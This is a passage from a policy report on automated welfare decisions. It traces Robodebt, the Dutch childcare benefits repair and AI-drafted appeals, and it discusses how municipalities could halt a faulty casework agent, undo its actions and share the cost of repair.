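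DHS applied each ruling only to the person who had won, usually by obtaining other evidence of her income, and continued to average everyone else's. It appealed none of the rulings. An appeal would have moved the argument to the second tier, where journalists and other recipients could have read it. The departments' agreement required DHS to refer the early rulings to DSS, whose head had a legal duty to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but DHS did not refer them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at DHS, admitted that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

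Under these conditions, each defeat cost the government only one debt and brought no publicity, so it had no financial reason to defend the method or to abandon it.

In September 2017 Carney learned that the government would not renew his appointment. The commission found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney then published his legal criticism in a journal, and a tribunal member relied on the article in a ruling that DHS did refer to DSS. This prompted DSS to consult the law firm Clayton Utz, which advised in an August 2018 draft that the department could not lawfully determine entitlements by averaging. DSS never had the draft finalised, and the scheme ran for another year.

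#### The court case and the royal commission

Two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised DHS in March that averaging could not establish the applicant's debt. DHS recalculated the debt from other evidence and got zero, hoping the case would end without a ruling. But at its lawyers' suggestion, it also asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, for an opinion. He concluded in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady wage.

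The government then settled the second case, *Amato*. As part of the settlement, the court declared in November 2019 that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and later repaid or cancelled those it had raised. By then, Robodebt had produced 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

The royal commission reported in July 2023, after hearing 115 witnesses. It called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and criticised the bodies that should have hindered the scheme, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal. The criticism is somewhat harsh on the tribunal's members. Many of them had ruled correctly years before the court did, but they could not extend their rulings to anyone other than the person appealing.

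### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which directly concern automated decisions. One asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework, under which people would have a clear route to review, departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The other proposes a body to monitor and audit automated systems for technical quality, fairness and ease of use. A further group, on appeals, asks the government to publish important first-tier rulings and make sure that senior officials see them.

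In November 2023, the Australian Government said it accepted all 56 of the recommendations it counted, either fully or in principle. It rejected a 57th, unnumbered in the commission's list, which was to repeal the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. Its acceptance of the two recommendations on automation was weak because it undertook only to consider a legal framework and an audit body, as iTnews reported in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

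Appeals have improved more than the control of automation. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. It can publish important welfare rulings, and its president can report systemic problems to ministers, department heads and a revived Administrative Review Council. The department concerned then has three months to tell the council what it has done. A senior panel can take up cases that raise wider issues, and other members must consider its rulings. Since 2025 public servants have had a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman.

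Carney considers the individual right to appeal largely restored but doubts that it will catch the next faulty system. The first problem that the tribunal's president referred to the council, in December 2024, was that income had been allocated to the wrong fortnights. The council declined to hold an inquiry, though the department had already paused recovery of the affected debts. The tribunal did not detect another automated system, which had been unlawfully cancelling jobseekers' payments since 2022. The responsible department eventually paused that system itself. By July 2025 the tribunal had published 104 of the more than 4,300 social security decisions it had finalised. Published rulings have little effect if the department ignores them, but later claimants' lawyers can cite them.

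The government can also respond to legal doubts by changing the law. In 2025 it introduced legislation to retrospectively legalise the collection of more than $4 billion in welfare debts, according to *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*, a statement by the Australian Greens, an opposing party. The Greens also complain that the government has not restored the six-year limit on debt recovery that the commission recommended. Retrospective legislation is harsh on the people who owe the money, but it at least requires a public vote in parliament, which the officials behind Robodebt had avoided.

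Most of the recommendations on automation remain unfulfilled in late 2026. Under an amendment to the Privacy Act that takes effect on 10 December, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies that they use programs for significant decisions, but need not explain how the programs work. BTW Media reports that the government's progress update in March still listed the legal framework and audit work as ongoing. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) describes a bill by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney that would carry out both recommendations on automation, and notes that the government has not committed to such safeguards.

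Municipalities that share software could use a version of the Australian referral power. Ankestyrelsen already advises municipalities and coordinates their practice. It could also be required to notify the joint buyer, the supplier and the ministry when the same fault appears in appeals from several municipalities. All three could be required to answer by a deadline. Australia's tribunal can report a problem to one national government that controls both the rule and the software. In the KY case no single Danish body controlled both, so the same report would have needed at least three recipients.

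### When appeals become cheap to write

Robodebt recipients rarely appealed, partly because appealing was hard work. With a language model, anyone can now produce a legally phrased complaint in minutes, which could raise the share of wrongly refused people who appeal well above 10%.

Some authorities already report surges in demand. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) searched 12 countries for services where demand had risen and where officials or a reputable outside source blamed the public's use of AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, it kept 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions, and officials had pointed to AI in 58 of them. In 87% of cases, language models only made text easier to write, and people still handled the rest of the process. Despite its title, the paper offers little evidence of autonomous agents filing claims.

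Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely attributed the increase to AI-generated claims. Some submissions exceeded 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that the claimants had become more likely to win. Dutch municipalities have also faced a surge of objections to the property valuations they use for taxes.

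The study cannot show how much of this growth AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and officials with a backlog have a reason to blame it on a new technology. The study may also undercount AI use, since nobody notices it in a short, well-written form. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of American federal courts, examined the texts themselves. It estimates that a net 13.9% of free-form complaints filed by people without lawyers since generative AI became available show signs of AI drafting, and concludes that the work of screening such filings is growing faster than the courts can absorb it.

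How well appeals protect residents depends on the appeals board's capacity. Suppose 1,000 people are wrongly refused and AI raises the share who appeal from 10% to 30%. If the board still recognises 60% of the wrongful refusals it reviews, it corrects 180 cases instead of 60. But people whom the municipality correctly refused will also appeal more often. If the board's workload triples and its staff does not, it can spend only a third of the time on each case. If this cuts its recognition rate to 20%, it again corrects only 60 cases, even though three times as many wrongly refused people have appealed. If it spends as long on each case as before, the queue grows, and the resident waits longer to be able to wash at home. Denmark's appeals board, Ankestyrelsen, has little spare capacity, since its 2026 plan already includes shortening processing times and clearing a backlog.

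Governments can put obstacles in the way of appeals faster than they can hire staff, and they had done so in 14 of the 84 cases. The Dutch, for instance, stopped intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain objections. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, which people affected by an automated system may need to learn how it works. In 21 cases the authority had introduced AI tools of its own. Schmitz and colleagues expect obstacles to work but warn that fees and in-person appointments mostly deter poorer and more vulnerable people. A cap on appeals per person would not shorten a 4,000-page submission. *The New Pro Se* also favours changes on the courts' side over restrictions on the people who use them.

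A form with fixed fields for the disputed fact and the supporting evidence would keep appeals short without turning anybody away. It would also let the board sort appeals by what people dispute. If 300 residents from 60 municipalities wrote that nobody had read their physiotherapist's notes, the board could find the fault in the shared search without waiting for an auditor to happen to look there. If people had appealed against 5% of the Robodebt debts, the tribunal would have received almost 40,000 cases, and DHS could hardly have kept losing them one at a time in private.

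## Stopping a system and repairing its decisions

An appeal board that finds a fault in shared software can correct the case in front of it, but someone else has to switch the software off and deal with the decisions it has already influenced. Both tend to be slow. In the KY case, STAR discovered wrongful benefit reductions about 18 months before it suspended the requirement behind them. The Netherlands is still compensating parents almost six years after its cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal.

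### Who can halt a tool

| Body | What it can stop | Likely speed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipality | Its own use | The same day, if the software has a switch | It needs staff to take over the work |
| Supplier | A function, for every customer | Hours | It may not know that the output is unlawful |
| Ministry or national agency | Its own models, and rules it has issued | Days in theory, 18 months in the KY case | It often has no say over municipal contracts |
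| Data protection authority | Unlawful processing of personal data | Months, or sooner with a temporary ban | It does not judge social law |
| Court | The practice, or the legislation behind it | Years, unless it grants an urgent order | Somebody has to sue |

A municipality that runs its own model can stop it fastest. Rotterdam and Amsterdam both dropped theirs without needing anyone else's permission, while the municipalities that used KY could not turn it off themselves. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can use a "stop" button or similar procedure to bring them to a halt in a safe state.

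Data protection authorities can temporarily or permanently ban processing under the GDPR, but an opinion may be enough to stop a system. Schultz withdrew Asta after an opinion from Datatilsynet, and several Danish municipalities shut down systems that Datatilsynet had never examined. An opinion can therefore also stop harmless systems.

Courts have the most authority but usually act last. Before the SyRI judgment, no court anywhere had stopped a system of this kind because it violated human rights, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories*. But the judgment left the state free to legislate again, which it did with the 2024 act on data sharing.

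### When the body that sees the harm cannot stop it

Caseworkers and appeal boards usually see the harm first, while the supplier and the ministry control its causes. Each party can have a good reason to wait. The supplier wants a legal answer before it changes the product, the ministry wants evidence that the problem is widespread, and each municipality has only a few bad cases to show. In the invented example of 98 municipalities with the same faulty agent, the fault produces 980 wrong decisions a year. If the parties took as long as the Danish authorities did in the KY case, about a year and a half, another 1,470 people would get a wrong decision in the meantime.

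Before they start using the agent, the participants could agree that any municipality may pause a function for itself but must tell the others why. Once five had paused the same function for the same reason, the supplier would pause it for everyone until the ministry had answered the legal question in writing. Some pauses would be false alarms and cause weeks of manual work. A municipality short of money might also pause a function because it approved too many applications, so the ministry would need to see the reasons. The threshold could be lower for software that refuses applications or cuts payments than for software that writes minutes.

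### Stopping an agent halfway through a case

Suppose the municipality in the shower case halts its agent on a Tuesday morning. The agent has asked one resident for a medical statement by Friday. It has also queued a refusal to another resident, which a caseworker approved on Monday, to go out at noon. If the halt only prevents new tasks, the refusal still goes out. If it stops everything, the first resident's statement may arrive in an inbox that nobody reads, and the municipality may close her case as if she hadn't replied.

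A halt has to cover queued letters, scheduled payments and any other agents working on the same case. The municipality can withdraw the agent's access to the mail, payment and register systems, which works whatever the agent does next. It should not rely on instructing the agent to stop. After the halt, staff have to extend every deadline the agent has set.

The AI Act's "safe state" is harder to picture in casework than for a machine that can stop moving, because doing nothing can harm people. A person who lives on a monthly benefit is safest if payment continues at the last lawful rate, while a new applicant without income is not safe until a caseworker has handled the application.

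Next, the municipality needs a list of what the agent has done. Each item should give the case, the time, the action and, for a register change, the previous value. Without that value, staff know that a register entry is wrong but not what to restore.

| Action already taken | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sent | Withdraw it in a new letter and reopen the case | Months without a usable bathroom |
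| Payment cut or stopped | Pay the missing amount with interest | Rent arrears and creditors' fees |
| Payment too high | A caseworker decides whether to reclaim it | Money the resident spent in good faith |
| Register entry changed | Restore the old value and notify every office that copied it | Decisions those offices have made since |
| Diagnosis sent to a builder | Ask the builder to delete it | The builder has read it |

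Software could reverse some of these actions automatically, but it shouldn't reverse all of them. An authority usually cannot withdraw a favourable decision just because software made a mistake. A program that reclaimed every overpayment at once could also produce thousands of debts that nobody had checked, repeating Australia's Robodebt scheme on a smaller scale.

Finally, staff have to do the agent's work while it is stopped. The municipality in the earlier example has 6,000 cases a year, and each takes 90 minutes by hand or 30 minutes if staff fully check an agent's draft. If it employs only enough people for the checking, about 920 cases arrive during an eight-week halt and staff can handle about 310, which leaves more than 600 people waiting. A manager who foresees that queue has a strong incentive to decide that the fault is probably not very serious. A municipality could make halts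 more manageable by handling some cases by hand all year, which would also keep caseworkers practised, and by deciding in advance which applicants come first.

### The Dutch recovery operation

Parents who thought they were victims had to apply to the Dutch state for repair by the end of 2023. A special recovery office received 69,577 applications, including some that it accepted late for good reason (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026, figures as of the end of 2025). The office first ran a quick test on each application. In the full assessment that followed, a personal case handler went through the records year by year and wrote down the parent's own account.

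By the end of 2025, the office had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. About 14,740 of them, a third, had failed the quick test and were recognised only after the full assessment, which allowed more time and information. An independent committee reviewed planned rejections and disagreed with just over 3% of them in 2025.

A recognised parent receives at least €30,000. The formula includes 25% of the amount the parent lost, plus €500 for each half-year between the first bad news and the final decision. About 60% of parents received the minimum, and the average payment was about €40,400. The state had paid just over €1.7 billion of this compensation by the end of 2025, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate.

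The whole operation costs far more. Its budget was €11.3 billion at the start of 2026, and in October NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* put it at close to €12 billion. The €11.3 billion comes to about €258,000 per recognised parent, though it also covers children, former partners, cancelled debts and a recovery office with almost 1,900 full-time posts.

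#### The queue for further damages

Many parents' losses, such as a house, a business or years of income, exceeded the first payment. By June 2026 more than 20,000 had asked for additional damages, and the finance ministry expected 26,000. A committee used to assess each claim individually. At its pace the work would have taken another ten to twenty years, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament.

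The government therefore steered parents towards two faster routes based on standard amounts. One is the ministry's own online desk, and the other is SGH, a foundation started by Princess Laurentien, where parents tell their story and the foundation works out the damage. The ministry had budgeted for 14,000 settlements through SGH in 2025 but got about 1,300. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), SGH was completing around 300 a month in September 2026 and needed at least 675 to meet the government's deadline of the end of 2027. If that estimate was right, the remaining work would take until about mid-2029 at the present pace.

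Four out of five parents choose SGH, although it takes three times as long as the online desk, which can make an offer within a month. A parent ruined by a government office over a missing signature would understandably rather talk to a person outside it. In October the state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, and Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the deadline would probably slip.

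Dutch law lets people claim penalty payments when an authority decides too late. Penalties can speed up an office that has neglected a file, but they don't solve a shortage of assessors. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that they no longer worked as an incentive in the recovery operation. The ministry admitted that its system for damages could not handle the numbers and had not complied with the law. A district court nevertheless imposed penalties in July, according to an SGH newsletter headline.

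#### What the old records could prove

The old files have caused a dispute about whether the state compensated the wrong people. A parent could be recognised as eligible for compensation if the tax office had stopped her benefit without an individual assessment. In some cases the office said the parent had never answered its letters but could not show that it had sent any. The government's internal audit service found that the office's database of incoming and outgoing mail was reliable, and the ministry admits that not using it may affect whether the spending was lawful.

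In June the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. At €30,000 or more each, those payments would total at least €600 million. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases had delayed help for real victims.

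Palmen called the account incorrect and incomplete because the database shows that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent responded, and because recognition often rested on several grounds. This is a fair objection to judging any single parent by the database, but it also means that nobody can say how many of the 20,000 were victims. Palmen refuses to reassess the parents because that would put them through renewed uncertainty, and they may keep the money. That seems right, since a second investigation would treat people as suspects again over records the state had failed to consult.

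#### Debts and the part of the municipalities

Public creditors stopped collecting a parent's debts from before 2021 as soon as she applied, before the state had decided whether she was a victim. If the office recognised her as one, they cancelled the debts. Criminal fines were an exception. By the end of 2025 public bodies had cancelled about €1.06 billion, and the state had paid private creditors another €215.8 million in arrears. An emergency procedure protected 242 parents from eviction or the seizure of their belongings.

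A pause in debt collection also has to end. The tax authority's benefits office stopped collecting debts from about 104,000 people, including partners, and restarted with about 64,000 of them. Some had newer debts that the scheme does not cancel. The office is visiting vulnerable parents at home if it can't reach them by telephone.

Municipalities had played only a marginal part in the scandal, but they do much of the personal work of the repair. They help families with money, housing, care, family life and employment, and had drawn up 23,675 support plans by the end of 2024. They also looked for young people in debt whose parents were victims. After a one-time sharing of data by the tax authority and the recovery office, municipalities reached on average 56% of the young people they had not known about.

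Municipalities received clear rules late. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that the cabinet sent parliament a bill in October 2026 that sets out the steps, time limits and available help. The cabinet also plans to make 1 September 2027 the last day to request municipal support. Children's ombudsmen have criticised what happened to the student debts of the children of benefits scandal victims, and the national student finance agency has since opened a special telephone line for these children.

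### Robodebt: refunds and two settlements

The Australian government knew whom it had charged. In June 2026 the Federal Court judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of roughly $751 million. The figure of 433,000 is lower than the 526,000 usually mentioned, perhaps because the judge counted only people with debts based on averaging.

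Most refunds went out in late 2020, and nobody had to win an appeal to get one. The government agreed to settle the class action that year, and the court approved the deal in June 2021. Settlement payments of about $112 million followed in September 2022. Services Australia, the agency that succeeded DHS, calculated them much like interest on the money people had repaid, according to its page *Robodebt class action settlement*. Spread over everyone who had repaid money, they come to about $300 each. The payments compensated people for being without their money, but not for illness, lost homes or years of distress.

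News reports often describe this first round as a payout of more than $1.8 billion, as in SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. Most of that must have been refunds and debts the government stopped claiming, rather than compensation, because it had collected only $751 million.

The royal commission changed the case by publishing thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two claimants then tried to reopen the settlement, arguing that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. The parties reached a new agreement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million more, made up of $475 million in compensation, up to $60 million to administer the settlement and $13.5 million for legal costs. A litigation funder gets $35 million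 of the compensation.

Claimants can choose a quick fixed payment or an individual assessment.

| Claimant's situation | Fixed payment | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Paid money on an unlawful debt that the government never replaced with an equal or larger lawful one | $1,750 without further evidence | Available |
| Paid nothing on the unlawful debt, or owed at least as much after a lawful recalculation | $1,000, with proof of harm | Available |
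| Close to somebody whose death the debt contributed to, and psychiatrically ill as a result | None | Required |
| Debt based on income details the person sent in reply to a Robodebt letter | None | Not available |

An individual assessment can award up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness and up to $20,000 for other non-economic loss, as well as compensation for financial loss. Damages for especially offensive conduct have no limit. The assessment requires evidence and is slow. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October, fixed payments are expected by March 2027 and the first individual payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The government has promised to exempt the payments from tax and from the income test for benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt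 from tax*. Otherwise, it could have taken back part of the compensation through the same benefit system.

About 125,000 of the 433,000 people (29%) have registered, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Some of the others may have had little to claim, but some may have missed the notice, because the agency sent many by post or to online inboxes, where people had also missed their first Robodebt letter.

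### Reopening cases that nobody appealed

Both countries found many more victims than the appeals had, but how they found them affected who got money. A scheme that requires applications depends on people recognising what happened to them and trusting the authority again. The Dutch scheme for people wronged over rent, healthcare and child benefits requires no application. The recovery office already knows who they are, so it writes to them and pays them. By the end of 2025, about 4,800 people had received money because the tax office had wrongly accused them of malice or gross negligence.

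Municipalities with a faulty agent could do the same. They would list every refusal since the agent was introduced in which it did not check the physiotherapist's register, stop collecting any related debts and have a caseworker check the register. If the physiotherapist's note supports the resident, they would grant the shower and tell her why. If the caseworker finds nothing, a letter should still invite her to send evidence, since a third of the Dutch victims were identified only after a fuller assessment. Residents who have moved or died would need separate searches. The list depends on a log of the agent's searches, as the Dutch dispute over old mail shows.

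### Who pays

Either the body that signed a decision or the body that caused the mistake can pay for the repair. In the KY case, the municipalities, which had signed the decisions, paid. The Dutch state is paying for an error made at national level. Robodebt involved only the national level, and there too the government is paying, rather than the officials whom the claimants accused.

Making the signatory pay is quick and simple for residents, and it gives the municipality a reason to check its drafts. But it penalises the municipality for reviewing past decisions, since each wrongful refusal it finds adds to its costs, and it keeps the price of the shower for any it misses. It also gives the other parties little reason to act. Suppose each of the 980 wrongful refusals costs €3,000 to repair in staff time, interest and compensation, on top of the shower. The total is about €30,000 per municipality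 and €2.9 million nationally. If the company charges €200,000 to correct the search, no municipality will buy the correction alone, though together they would save many times the price.

If the body that made the error pays for the repair, the cost falls on whoever can prevent the next one. A ministry that had to pay for errors caused by its ambiguous guidance would write it more carefully. However, caseworkers' employers would have less reason to check for mistakes they didn't have to pay for, and it may take years to establish who was at fault. In the shower case, the ministry's guidance, the company's search and the municipality's caseload all contributed, and the resident could wait for a bathroom while the three bodies argued over fault. A payer that doesn't do the repair work may also ask for a lot of proof. SGH's method has cost more than planned partly because the ministry wants many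 documents on each parent's damage.

When several controllers or processors share responsibility for damage from unlawful processing, the GDPR already makes each liable to the victim for all of it and lets the one that pays reclaim the others' shares. Municipalities could put the same rule in their contracts, with a fixed share for themselves so that they still have a reason to check. If that share were a fifth, each municipality would pay about €6,000 in the example, leaving €2.35 million for the others. The company would then have good reason to spend €200,000 on the search, unless it had negotiated a cap on its liability, which many suppliers will try to do. A contract between a municipality and a company cannot bind the ministry, so Parliament would have to make the ministry pay for the consequences of its guidance.
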